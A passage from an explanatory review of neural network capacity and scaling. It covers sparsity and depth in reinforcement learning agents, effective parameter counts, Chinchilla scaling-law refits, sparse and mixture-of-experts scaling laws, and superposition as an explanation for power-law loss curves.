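- In the network that was wider throughout, many neurons in the dense layers were dormant but few in the encoder were.
- Gradual pruning, RigL and fixed random sparsity all worked better when they removed weights only from the dense part of the network than when they removed them from the encoder as well.

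Adding residual blocks to the encoder also raised the score of a network with an oversized dense layer. The score therefore seems to depend on the encoder's features as well as on the number of weights that receive them.

With pooling, Rainbow improved as its dense layer grew to as much as eight times the usual width. In a comparison on 20 games, pooling also beat pruning, soft mixtures of experts, weight decay and layer normalization. It was also faster, because the sparse methods still computed with the weights they had set to zero. But even at eight times the usual width, the pooled connection has 131,072 weights, about a fifteenth as many as the standard one, so the agent uses more neurons but not more weights in this part of the network.

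Sokar and Castro studied only agents that learn from images, and don't know whether their explanation applies to networks without a separate encoder.

### Sparse from the start

Many robot-control agents receive measurements such as joint angles instead of images. They have a policy network, called the actor, and a value network, called the critic. Two designs from 2024, BRO and SimBa, added residual connections and layer normalization, which made it possible to enlarge these networks. SimBa also rescales the incoming measurements.

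Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested larger versions of SimBa on four difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. Performance improved up to about 17 million weights and then fell. They raised this limit by permanently deleting randomly chosen weights before training, taking a higher share from larger layers.

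The effect of sparsity depended on the network's size. In a network of 109 million weights, higher sparsity consistently improved performance up to the highest level tested, 90%, and raised returns by as much as 40%. The default network, with 4.5 million weights, gained a little from low sparsity but performed worse at high levels. This is unsurprising, since 90% sparsity leaves the small network with 450,000 weights and the large one with about 11 million.

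Comparing networks with equal numbers of trainable weights is more informative. In reinforcement learning, a large sparse network with random connections did better than a smaller dense one, but a sparse ResNet-50 with random connections did worse than its smaller dense counterpart.

Ma and colleagues also found that the large dense network had a lower effective rank than the small one, and that sparsity raised the large network's rank. Periodic resets helped the large dense network a lot but did not help the large sparse one, so sparsity seems to have prevented the loss of plasticity that resets repair. Sparsity also reduced interference between training examples, meaning that an update for one situation had less effect on the others.

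The same group then asked which parts of an agent need sparsity. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used an agent with three separately trained parts and enlarged each in turn, with 60% sparsity in the sparse versions:

| Part | What it learns | Best training for large versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder | to predict rewards and what happens next | all weights |
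| Critic | values, by bootstrapping | sparse, with connections that change (RigL) |
| Actor | actions that the critic rates highly | sparse, with fixed random connections |

The encoder needed no sparsity once it had layer normalization, residual connections and an activation function smoother than ReLU. Large dense critics did badly even with the best architecture. Changing the connections during training helped critics but made large actors unstable.

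Enlarging all three parts gave the agent 362 million weights, and the original design failed completely at that size. Adding residual connections prevented the failure, and choosing the training method separately for each part improved performance further. The group concludes that architecture matters most and that sparsity adds a smaller benefit. The detailed comparisons covered only two tasks, though the combined method also improved SAC and another standard algorithm.

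### A thousand layers

The training objective can matter as much as the architecture. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated robots to reach goals with networks of up to 1,024 layers. Such agents usually have two to five layers.

The critic in their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, consists of two networks trained without bootstrapping. One turns a situation and an action into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a goal. The training goals are situations that the robot reached. The networks learn to tell which goal followed from the action and which were taken from other attempts, which is in effect a classification task. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic associates with the desired goal.

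The other ingredients were residual connections, layer normalization, a smooth activation function called Swish, and fast simulators that supplied plenty of data. Removing layer normalization or replacing Swish with ReLU made deep networks much worse. The scores below are the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near its goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
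| Robot arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid reaches a goal | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The gain in the last row is roughly thousandfold, mainly because the shallow network almost never succeeded. Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. In the open humanoid task, a 4-layer agent threw itself towards the goal, while a 16-layer agent walked. In the U-shaped maze, performance kept improving with 256 and 1,024 layers, and some of the deeper agents learned to vault the wall. In the 1,024-layer run, only the critic was that deep, because training became unstable when the actor was equally deep. That run took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for four layers.

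Adding depth also improved performance more than adding width, and with fewer weights. In all three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them, eight layers of width 256 beat four layers of width 2,048. A layer of width 256 has about 65,500 weights and one of width 2,048 has about 4.2 million, so the deeper network had roughly a thirtieth as many weights in total.

Extra layers may help partly because a better agent collects better data. To separate this effect from learning better from the same data, the team trained a deep and a shallow network on data collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. So depth helped the agent learn from good data but didn't make up for poor data.

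On the same tasks, standard bootstrapping methods gained nothing from having more than four layers. This suggests that the objective affects whether depth helps, but the methods differ in other ways too. Soft actor-critic, a bootstrapping method, still did about as well as the deepest contrastive agents in the two humanoid mazes. Depth gave the contrastive method little benefit in offline training on fixed datasets, and in two of three tests, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance.

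### Larger agents in 2026

Bootstrapped value networks can also benefit from size. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained transformers as value networks on fixed datasets of robot tasks. Value networks in this setting usually have about a million weights. On one group of five tasks, enlarging a plain transformer reduced its success rate from 46% to 6%. As the network grew, its attention became more concentrated on a few tokens, each representing one measurement or one component of the action.

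TQL controls the entropy of the attention, which measures how widely it is spread. Attention spread evenly over 50 tokens has an entropy of ln 50, or about 3.9, while attention on a single token has an entropy of zero. TQL adds a term to the loss that keeps the entropy close to a chosen target, and it adjusts the strength of this term separately in each layer. With this term, average performance on 25 tasks rose by 43% as the network grew from 0.4 million to 26 million weights. The performance of the earlier methods in the comparison fell by 10.6% on average over the same range. TQL deletes no weights and still learns by bootstrapping.

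Mixtures of experts have also spread from Atari to robot control. *ScaleMoE*, presented in 2026, adds up to 64 experts to the actor and critic of SimBa and another recent design. Performance rose with the number of experts and exceeded that of single networks with at least as many weights.

Enlarging only the actor seems to help much less. In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026), an actor with 106 million weights trained without trouble, but with the critic kept at its usual size, it did not perform much better than an actor with 290,000.

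The most systematic results come from Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They used A2C, an actor-critic method, to train agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. For each of several computing budgets, they trained networks of different widths and found the best one. In both games, a tenfold increase in the budget made the best network about 2.7 times as large, measured by the computation needed for each frame, so most of the extra computation went into playing more frames.

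They fitted this rule to small runs and tested it with ten times as much computation. The predicted network size was 3% too high in Craftax and 31% too high in Starpilot, but in both games the predicted network performed almost as well as the best one. A final run, with another tenfold increase in computation, scored 54.0% on Craftax, where the previous best was 20.6%. That run also used 135 billion frames of play, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent, so the improvement can't be due to network size alone.

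The best network size didn't always grow with the compute budget. At one small budget in Craftax, a larger network outperformed a smaller one. With three times the computation, the smaller network did better, and after another roughly threefold increase, the larger one did better again. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were giving up one skill, fighting enemies, as they learned a more rewarding one, entering a dungeon. An agent that replaces a skill needs less capacity than one that adds a skill, and a smaller network can play more frames with the same computation. Comparing networks at a single budget can therefore be misleading about whether an agent benefits from a larger one.

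### Surplus weights or unsuitable networks?

Agents might gain little from extra weights because their tasks don't need them, or because the architecture and training objective prevent the network from using them. The first explanation fits with agents being able to lose 90% or more of their weights without harm, but it can't explain why adding weights makes agents worse. A wider network could match a narrower one by setting its extra weights to zero. If those weights were just unnecessary, the score should stay the same, so something about training must make them harmful.

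TQL is the clearest evidence that architecture and training can prevent an agent from benefiting from a larger network. Scaling a plain transformer to 26 million weights hurt its performance, but the same size helped once its attention stayed spread out. The large dense encoders in the module-specific experiments and the very deep contrastive agents also improved without having any weights removed. Bootstrapping makes large networks harder to train, but it doesn't rule out gains from size, since TQL and A2C both use it and still gain.

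The Atari results do less to rule out the first explanation. Pruning and pooling let agents benefit from wider layers, but the successful networks had far fewer weights than the standard design in the connection after the encoder. Atari games may not need the missing weights, and these experiments don't show that a better network could have used them.

When Ma and colleagues used random sparsity to spread the same number of trainable weights over more neurons, performance improved. The extra neurons helped, but fully connecting them hurt performance.

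## How does effective capacity grow with the number of parameters?

Language models improve fairly reliably as they get larger, unlike many reinforcement learning agents. How their effective capacity changes with size depends on the measure. The number of bits a model can store rises roughly in proportion to its number of weights, but the number of weights whose values the training data determine can fall as a network grows.

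### Weights that the data determine

A network with a million weights can't learn a million separate things from 100 examples. The examples settle some combinations of weights and leave the others free. In 1992 David MacKay proposed counting the settled ones with the formula

effective number of parameters = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

where λᵢ is the curvature of the loss along direction i. These directions are combinations of weights whose effects on the loss don't interact, and their curvatures are the eigenvalues of the table of second derivatives. The constant α says how strongly training prefers small weights before it sees any data. If the loss rises steeply along a direction, the data have settled it, and it counts as almost 1. A flat direction counts as almost 0. With α at 1, four weights might give:

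| Curvature | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 2.41 |

By this count, the data determine about 2.4 of the four parameters.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied the formula to modern networks. They proved that when a linear model has *k* more weights than examples, the data leave at least *k* directions undetermined. Neural networks seem to behave similarly. Maddox and colleagues trained a network with 2,181 weights to classify 1,000 points arranged in a spiral, then moved the weights along the 500 flattest directions by about half the length of the weight vector. No point's predicted label changed, whereas a move about a hundredth as long along the three steepest directions visibly shifted the boundary between the classes.

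Among ResNet-18 image classifiers wide enough to bring their training loss close to zero, wider networks had a lower effective number of parameters and lower loss on test images. A network only just large enough to fit its training data needs precisely set weights, so the loss rises steeply around the solution. A wider network can fit the same data in many more ways, and training tends to find flatter solutions.

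A low count is a good sign only when the training loss is also low, since a network that has learned nothing also has few determined directions. The ResNet counts also used only the 100 largest eigenvalues, so they couldn't have exceeded 100 at any width. And the count depends on how the function is parameterized. A ReLU neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 computes the same function as one with weights of 10 and 0.1. If the loss is half the squared error on a single input of 1 with a target of 1, the only nonzero curvature is about 2 for the first neuron and 100 for the second. With α at 1, the same function counts as 0.67 or 0.99 parameters. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks that share a parameterization.

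### The local learning coefficient

Curvature also misses some differences between flat directions. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at w = 0, as does a loss that doesn't depend on w at all. The local learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, can tell them apart. It looks at all the weight settings near the trained one whose loss is within ε of the trained loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to

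ε^r

and r is the local learning coefficient. For the loss w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so dividing ε by 16 makes it 4 times as short and r is 1/2. For w⁴, it becomes only twice as short and r is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss has an r of 0. Doubling r gives a number of effective parameters, which is 1 for w² and a half for w⁴, as in the count of Bushnaq and colleagues.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this number to compression. A large region of good settings means that the weights don't need much precision. In their derivation, storing a model with d weights to within a loss tolerance of ε takes about

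(r / d) × log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. Cutting the tolerance to a quarter therefore costs one more bit for each effective parameter.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training, using sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each copy, they estimated r and found how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Copies with a larger r needed finer rounding, and over much of training the points lay close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). But both quantities rose during training, and any two quantities that grow steadily as a model learns could produce a similar line. Replacing weight matrices with lower-rank ones gave a looser relationship, which broke down late in training for the largest model. They also removed attention heads at random and retrained,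 but the results were too irregular to compare with r.

The estimates are also far too low, in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. An r of 500 would give a billion-weight model only 1,000 effective parameters, which is hard to reconcile with language models storing about 2 bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues call the values unrealistic and note that they depend on the settings of the sampling method. For now, the coefficient may help researchers compare stages of one model's training, but it can't be used to estimate what fraction of a large model's weights do useful work.

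### What doubling the weights buys

Effective capacity can instead mean performance, and the best-known formula for this comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues. In 2022 they trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and fitted their losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/D^β the extra loss from having too little data. The formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions.

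Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure and fitted the formula again. They got

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The original exponent for N was almost the same, at 0.339. With an exponent of 0.34, doubling the number of weights multiplies the size-dependent loss by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, a cut of 21%. The cut is always 21%, but it applies to a smaller and smaller remainder. These figures follow from the refitted formula:

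| Weights | Size-dependent loss | Reduction from doubling the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 0.077 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 0.034 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 0.015 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 0.007 |

Halving the size-dependent loss takes about seven times as many weights.

### How far to trust the formula

In the original fit, Hoffmann and colleagues' program stopped before it had found the best values, so the formula recommended about 70 training tokens per weight. Their other two methods recommended about 20, as does the refit. Stopping early also made the result look far too precise. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to know one of the exponents as exactly as reported. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) read the data from the figure again by a more exact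 method and found a confidence interval more than forty times as wide as the published one, but it agreed that weights and training data should grow at about the same rate.

That conclusion has survived other problems too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to count the weights of the original models. The counts differed by up to 15.2%, but the choice between them did not meaningfully change the results. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias in another of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, which fits a parabola to the losses at each computing budget. On published data from Llama 3, the bias leads to a model that is somewhat too small, which would waste about $1.4 million of computation in a training run of that size.

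Predictions far beyond the fitted models are much less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well. At 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, the fits gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the usual fitting method missed the best values, but better fitting doesn't always remove it. On artificial data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

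The 21% figure is therefore reliable for models like those in the data. The refitted exponent's standard error of 0.02 changes it by only about one percentage point in either direction. For models hundreds of times larger, the figure is an extrapolation.

### Diminishing returns without idle weights

A weight can be fully used and still lower the average loss very little, so the shrinking gains from added parameters don't show that large models leave more of their weights unused. Suppose that each weight stores exactly one fact, that a network learns the most common facts first, and that storing the k-th most common fact lowers the loss in proportion to 1/k^1.34. After a network has stored N facts, the missing facts contribute a loss roughly proportional to N^−0.34. Every weight in these networks is full, but doubling N cuts the remaining loss by only 21%, as in the Chinchilla law, because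 the added weights store rarer facts.

The loss formula can still say how much a network's weights are worth, if one uses it to compare two kinds of network. Given a model's size-dependent loss, the formula gives the number of weights an ordinary dense model (one without deleted weights) would need to match it:

equivalent dense size = (A / size-dependent loss)^(1/α)

A sparse model with 1 billion non-zero weights is equivalent to a dense model with 2 billion if its size-dependent loss is 0.281 instead of the usual 0.357. Both models must have trained on the same amount of data, or an effect of the data will be mistaken for an effect of the weights.

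### How much a sparse network is worth

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, fitted such a formula for networks that lose weights during training. They trained 48 text models and 112 image models, deleting the smallest weights gradually over the middle half of training until 50%, 75% or 87.5% were gone, and compared them with dense models. If S is the final sparsity and N the number of weights left, the size-dependent loss is

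(a(1 − S)^b + c) / N^0.245

for the text models, with a at 16.8, b at 0.722 and c at 45. The bracket equals 61.8 for a dense model and 51.2 at 75% sparsity. To lower its loss by the same proportion, a dense model would need (61.8/51.2)^(1/0.245), or about 2.16, times as many weights. The results for the three sparsities were:

| Sparsity | Equivalent dense size, per remaining weight | Equivalent dense size, as a share of the starting network |
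| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.59 | 80% |
| 75% | 2.16 | 54% |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 33% |

The image models gave almost identical multipliers. A network that ends with 1 billion weights at 75% sparsity performs like a dense one with 2.16 billion, but it started with 4 billion. Pruning therefore increases the effective capacity per remaining weight but reduces the network's total. Deleting half the weights reduces the effective size by about a fifth, so the deleted weights contributed something, though less than the remaining ones. The formula also implies that a remaining weight is never worth more than about 3.7 weights in a dense network, however high the sparsity. At extreme sparsities, Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw performance get worse.

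Sparsity patterns that suit hardware give smaller gains. If three of every four consecutive weights must be zero, the multiplier for the text models is 1.62 instead of 2.16, hardly better than at 50% sparsity. The 1.62 estimate is based on fewer runs.

Sparse training also takes more computation than training a dense network of the final size, because it starts with a larger network. For the text models, 50% sparsity became a better use of computation than dense training only after up to three times the optimal training length under the Chinchilla law, assuming hardware that can skip every zero. Without such hardware, it took about 70 times the optimal length. The models in the main experiments were small, with at most 85 million remaining weights, but the formula closely predicted the loss of a model that started with 2.3 billion weights and ended at 75% sparsity.

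### The average number of weights during training

*The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler rule with no special terms for sparsity. It keeps the Chinchilla formula but replaces N, the number of parameters, with the average number of weights the network had over the course of training. The paper fits this formula to 30 runs, with three starting sizes from 58 to 468 million weights, two training lengths and sparsities from 0% to 80%. The predicted losses were off by 0.016 on average, with errors of 0.007 for dense models and 0.03 at 60% sparsity.

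In their best schedule, a model spends the first quarter of its computation dense, loses weights during the next half, and trains at its final sparsity for the last quarter. Each token takes less computation as weights are removed, so the later stages cover more of the text. At 80% sparsity, the model trains on about 10% of the tokens with all its weights, 40% with half of them on average, and 50% with a fifth. The average over all tokens is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 40% of the starting number, which is twice the 20% that remain. By the rule, the finished model should match a dense one of twice its size.

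Jin and colleagues checked the rule on a larger pair of models. One started with 1.14 billion weights, and pruning removed half of them during training. The other was dense and had as many weights as the first averaged over training. The sparse model reached a loss of 2.44 and the dense one 2.46, although the dense model ended with 1.34 times as many weights. The paper labels these figures perplexities, but they are in the range of its losses. The two models' average scores on five multiple-choice and word-prediction tests were also almost the same.

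The rule fits the evidence from lottery tickets and RigL that weights can matter during training and be dispensable afterwards, but it can't hold at every sparsity. Under Frantar and colleagues' schedule, the average number of weights during training is 1.38 times the final number at 50% sparsity, 2.13 times at 75% and 3.63 times at 87.5%. The equivalent dense networks in their measurements had 1.59, 2.16 and 2.63 times the final number, so the rule agrees almost exactly with the measurements at 75% but not at 87.5%. A network pruned to a single weight on this schedule would have averaged 37.5% of its starting weights over training, but it couldn't match a dense network of that size. Jin and colleagues didn't test sparsities above 80%.

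The sparsity in these experiments has not yet saved computation in practice, because the software multiplied by the zeroed weights instead of skipping them. The sparsest runs may have used up to five times the theoretical amount of computation.

### Total and active weights

No single effective parameter count, such as the size of a dense model with the same loss, would describe a mixture-of-experts model well. The model's recall of facts depends mostly on its total number of weights, but the computation for each token depends only on the active weights.

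Studies of the best ratio of active to total weights in mixture-of-experts models have produced results that look contradictory. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) kept the computing budget and the number of active experts fixed and varied the total number of experts from 2 to 256. Loss kept falling as the active share shrank to 0.8%, the lowest share tested, and the advantage of a smaller share grew with the budget. Yet *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) calculates that the best active share is 40% for a model with 30 billion weights and 22% for one with 671 billion.

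The difference comes from what each study holds constant. When computation per token is fixed, adding inactive experts gives a model more room to store information, so more is better. Lowering the active share while keeping the total number of weights fixed reduces the computation for each token, which at some point does harm. A developer who also pays for that computation will choose a lower share than the one with the lowest loss, so the 2025 paper gives a range of sensible values. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the paper's open-model examples, has about 3 billion active weights out of 30 billion, or 10%, well under the theoretical 40%.

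Later work supports the result for fixed computation. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) varied the sparsity of the experts from 50% to 98.1% at five compute budgets. At every budget, as sparsity increased, the best model had more total weights, fewer active weights and a lower loss. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that the best division of computation between experts and attention also changes as the budget grows, and changes more slowly when a smaller share of the experts is active.

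These ratios describe how many weights a model could use for each token, but they don't measure how evenly it uses its experts. If four experts receive 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the tokens, the entropy of that split is 1.75 bits, which is equivalent to 2^1.75, or about 3.4, equally used experts. An expert that receives few tokens gets little training, but it may still hold rare knowledge that the model needs.

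### Do newer models get more out of each weight?

The scaling laws above compare models trained in similar ways, but training methods also improve. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) attempts to measure how fast, using a model's "capability density", or ability per parameter. This is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match the model's performance, divided by the number the model actually has. If a model with 4 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 2.

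*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that across 29 open base models, density doubled about every 3.3 months, or grew by a factor of 12 each year. If the trend held, a model with 8 billion weights could match a 100-billion-weight model from a year earlier. The trend can't hold for every ability. After three years, a model with about 36 million weights would have to match one with 70 billion, but at 2 bits per weight it could store only 9 megabytes of facts.

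The calculation also depends heavily on benchmarks. *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that nobody can measure a model's absolute capability, and it relies on widely used tests instead. Developers know these tests, so a small model can score as well as a larger one because its training text resembles the questions, even if it is less capable in general. Many small models are also trained by distillation, in which they learn from text written by large models. A rise in density may therefore reflect better large models to learn from, and doesn't show that a small model could have reached the same level without them.

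The densing law fails on Li's test of obscure facts. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, scores for models of a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month, or 15 a year. They actually rose by 0.13 points a month, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Li accepts that density rose on reasoning tests over the same years and attributes the rise to better use of the weights that handle language and procedures. If so, the densing law describes progress in only some skills.

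### Why superposition might produce a power law

Researchers still don't know why the loss follows a power law. The example with one fact per weight gives a power law only if the usefulness of facts also follows one, with the right exponent. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers an explanation that depends much less on the data. It starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap.

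Liu and colleagues studied a small model that compresses a list of features into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list. Each feature has its own direction in the m-dimensional space, and some features are much more common than others. They controlled how much superposition the model used by changing how strongly training shrinks the weights.

With little superposition, the model represented only the most common features, roughly one per dimension, and ignored the rest. Its loss was close to the total frequency of the ignored features, and it followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did. This is the same situation as when each weight stores one fact.

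With strong superposition, the model represented all the features, and its errors came from interference between them. In the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, the directions were 120 degrees apart, so each pair had a cosine of −0.5 and a squared overlap of 0.25. When many more directions share a space of m dimensions, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m. The loss from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width should halve it. This held for many patterns of feature frequency, but not when a few features were far more common than all the others.

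Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. As model width m increased, the size-dependent part of the loss fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. They also applied the theory to the Chinchilla models, whose number of weights grew in proportion to m^2.52. Doubling the number of weights in such a model makes it 32% wider, so the theory predicts a 24% cut in the size-dependent loss. The law fitted to the Chinchilla models gives 21%.

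The agreement is good for a theory with so few assumptions, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues found that the directions a model uses for different output tokens have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, but random directions have the same average. Some overlap is also unavoidable with more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, whatever the model does with its other features.

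The small model has no transformer layers either, so the theory covers only the loss from representing features, not the loss from processing them. In real model families, wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate, because designers keep width and depth in balance. They point out that between 70 and 700 billion weights, models have grown mainly in depth, so the 1/m rule might stop predicting the loss well in that range.

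If interference is the main source of the loss, a wider model improves by spreading all its features over more dimensions, rather than by using the new dimensions for new features. This slightly reduces the overlap between every pair of features. All of the added weights would then contribute to the improvement, even though each doubling in size reduces the loss by less than the one before.
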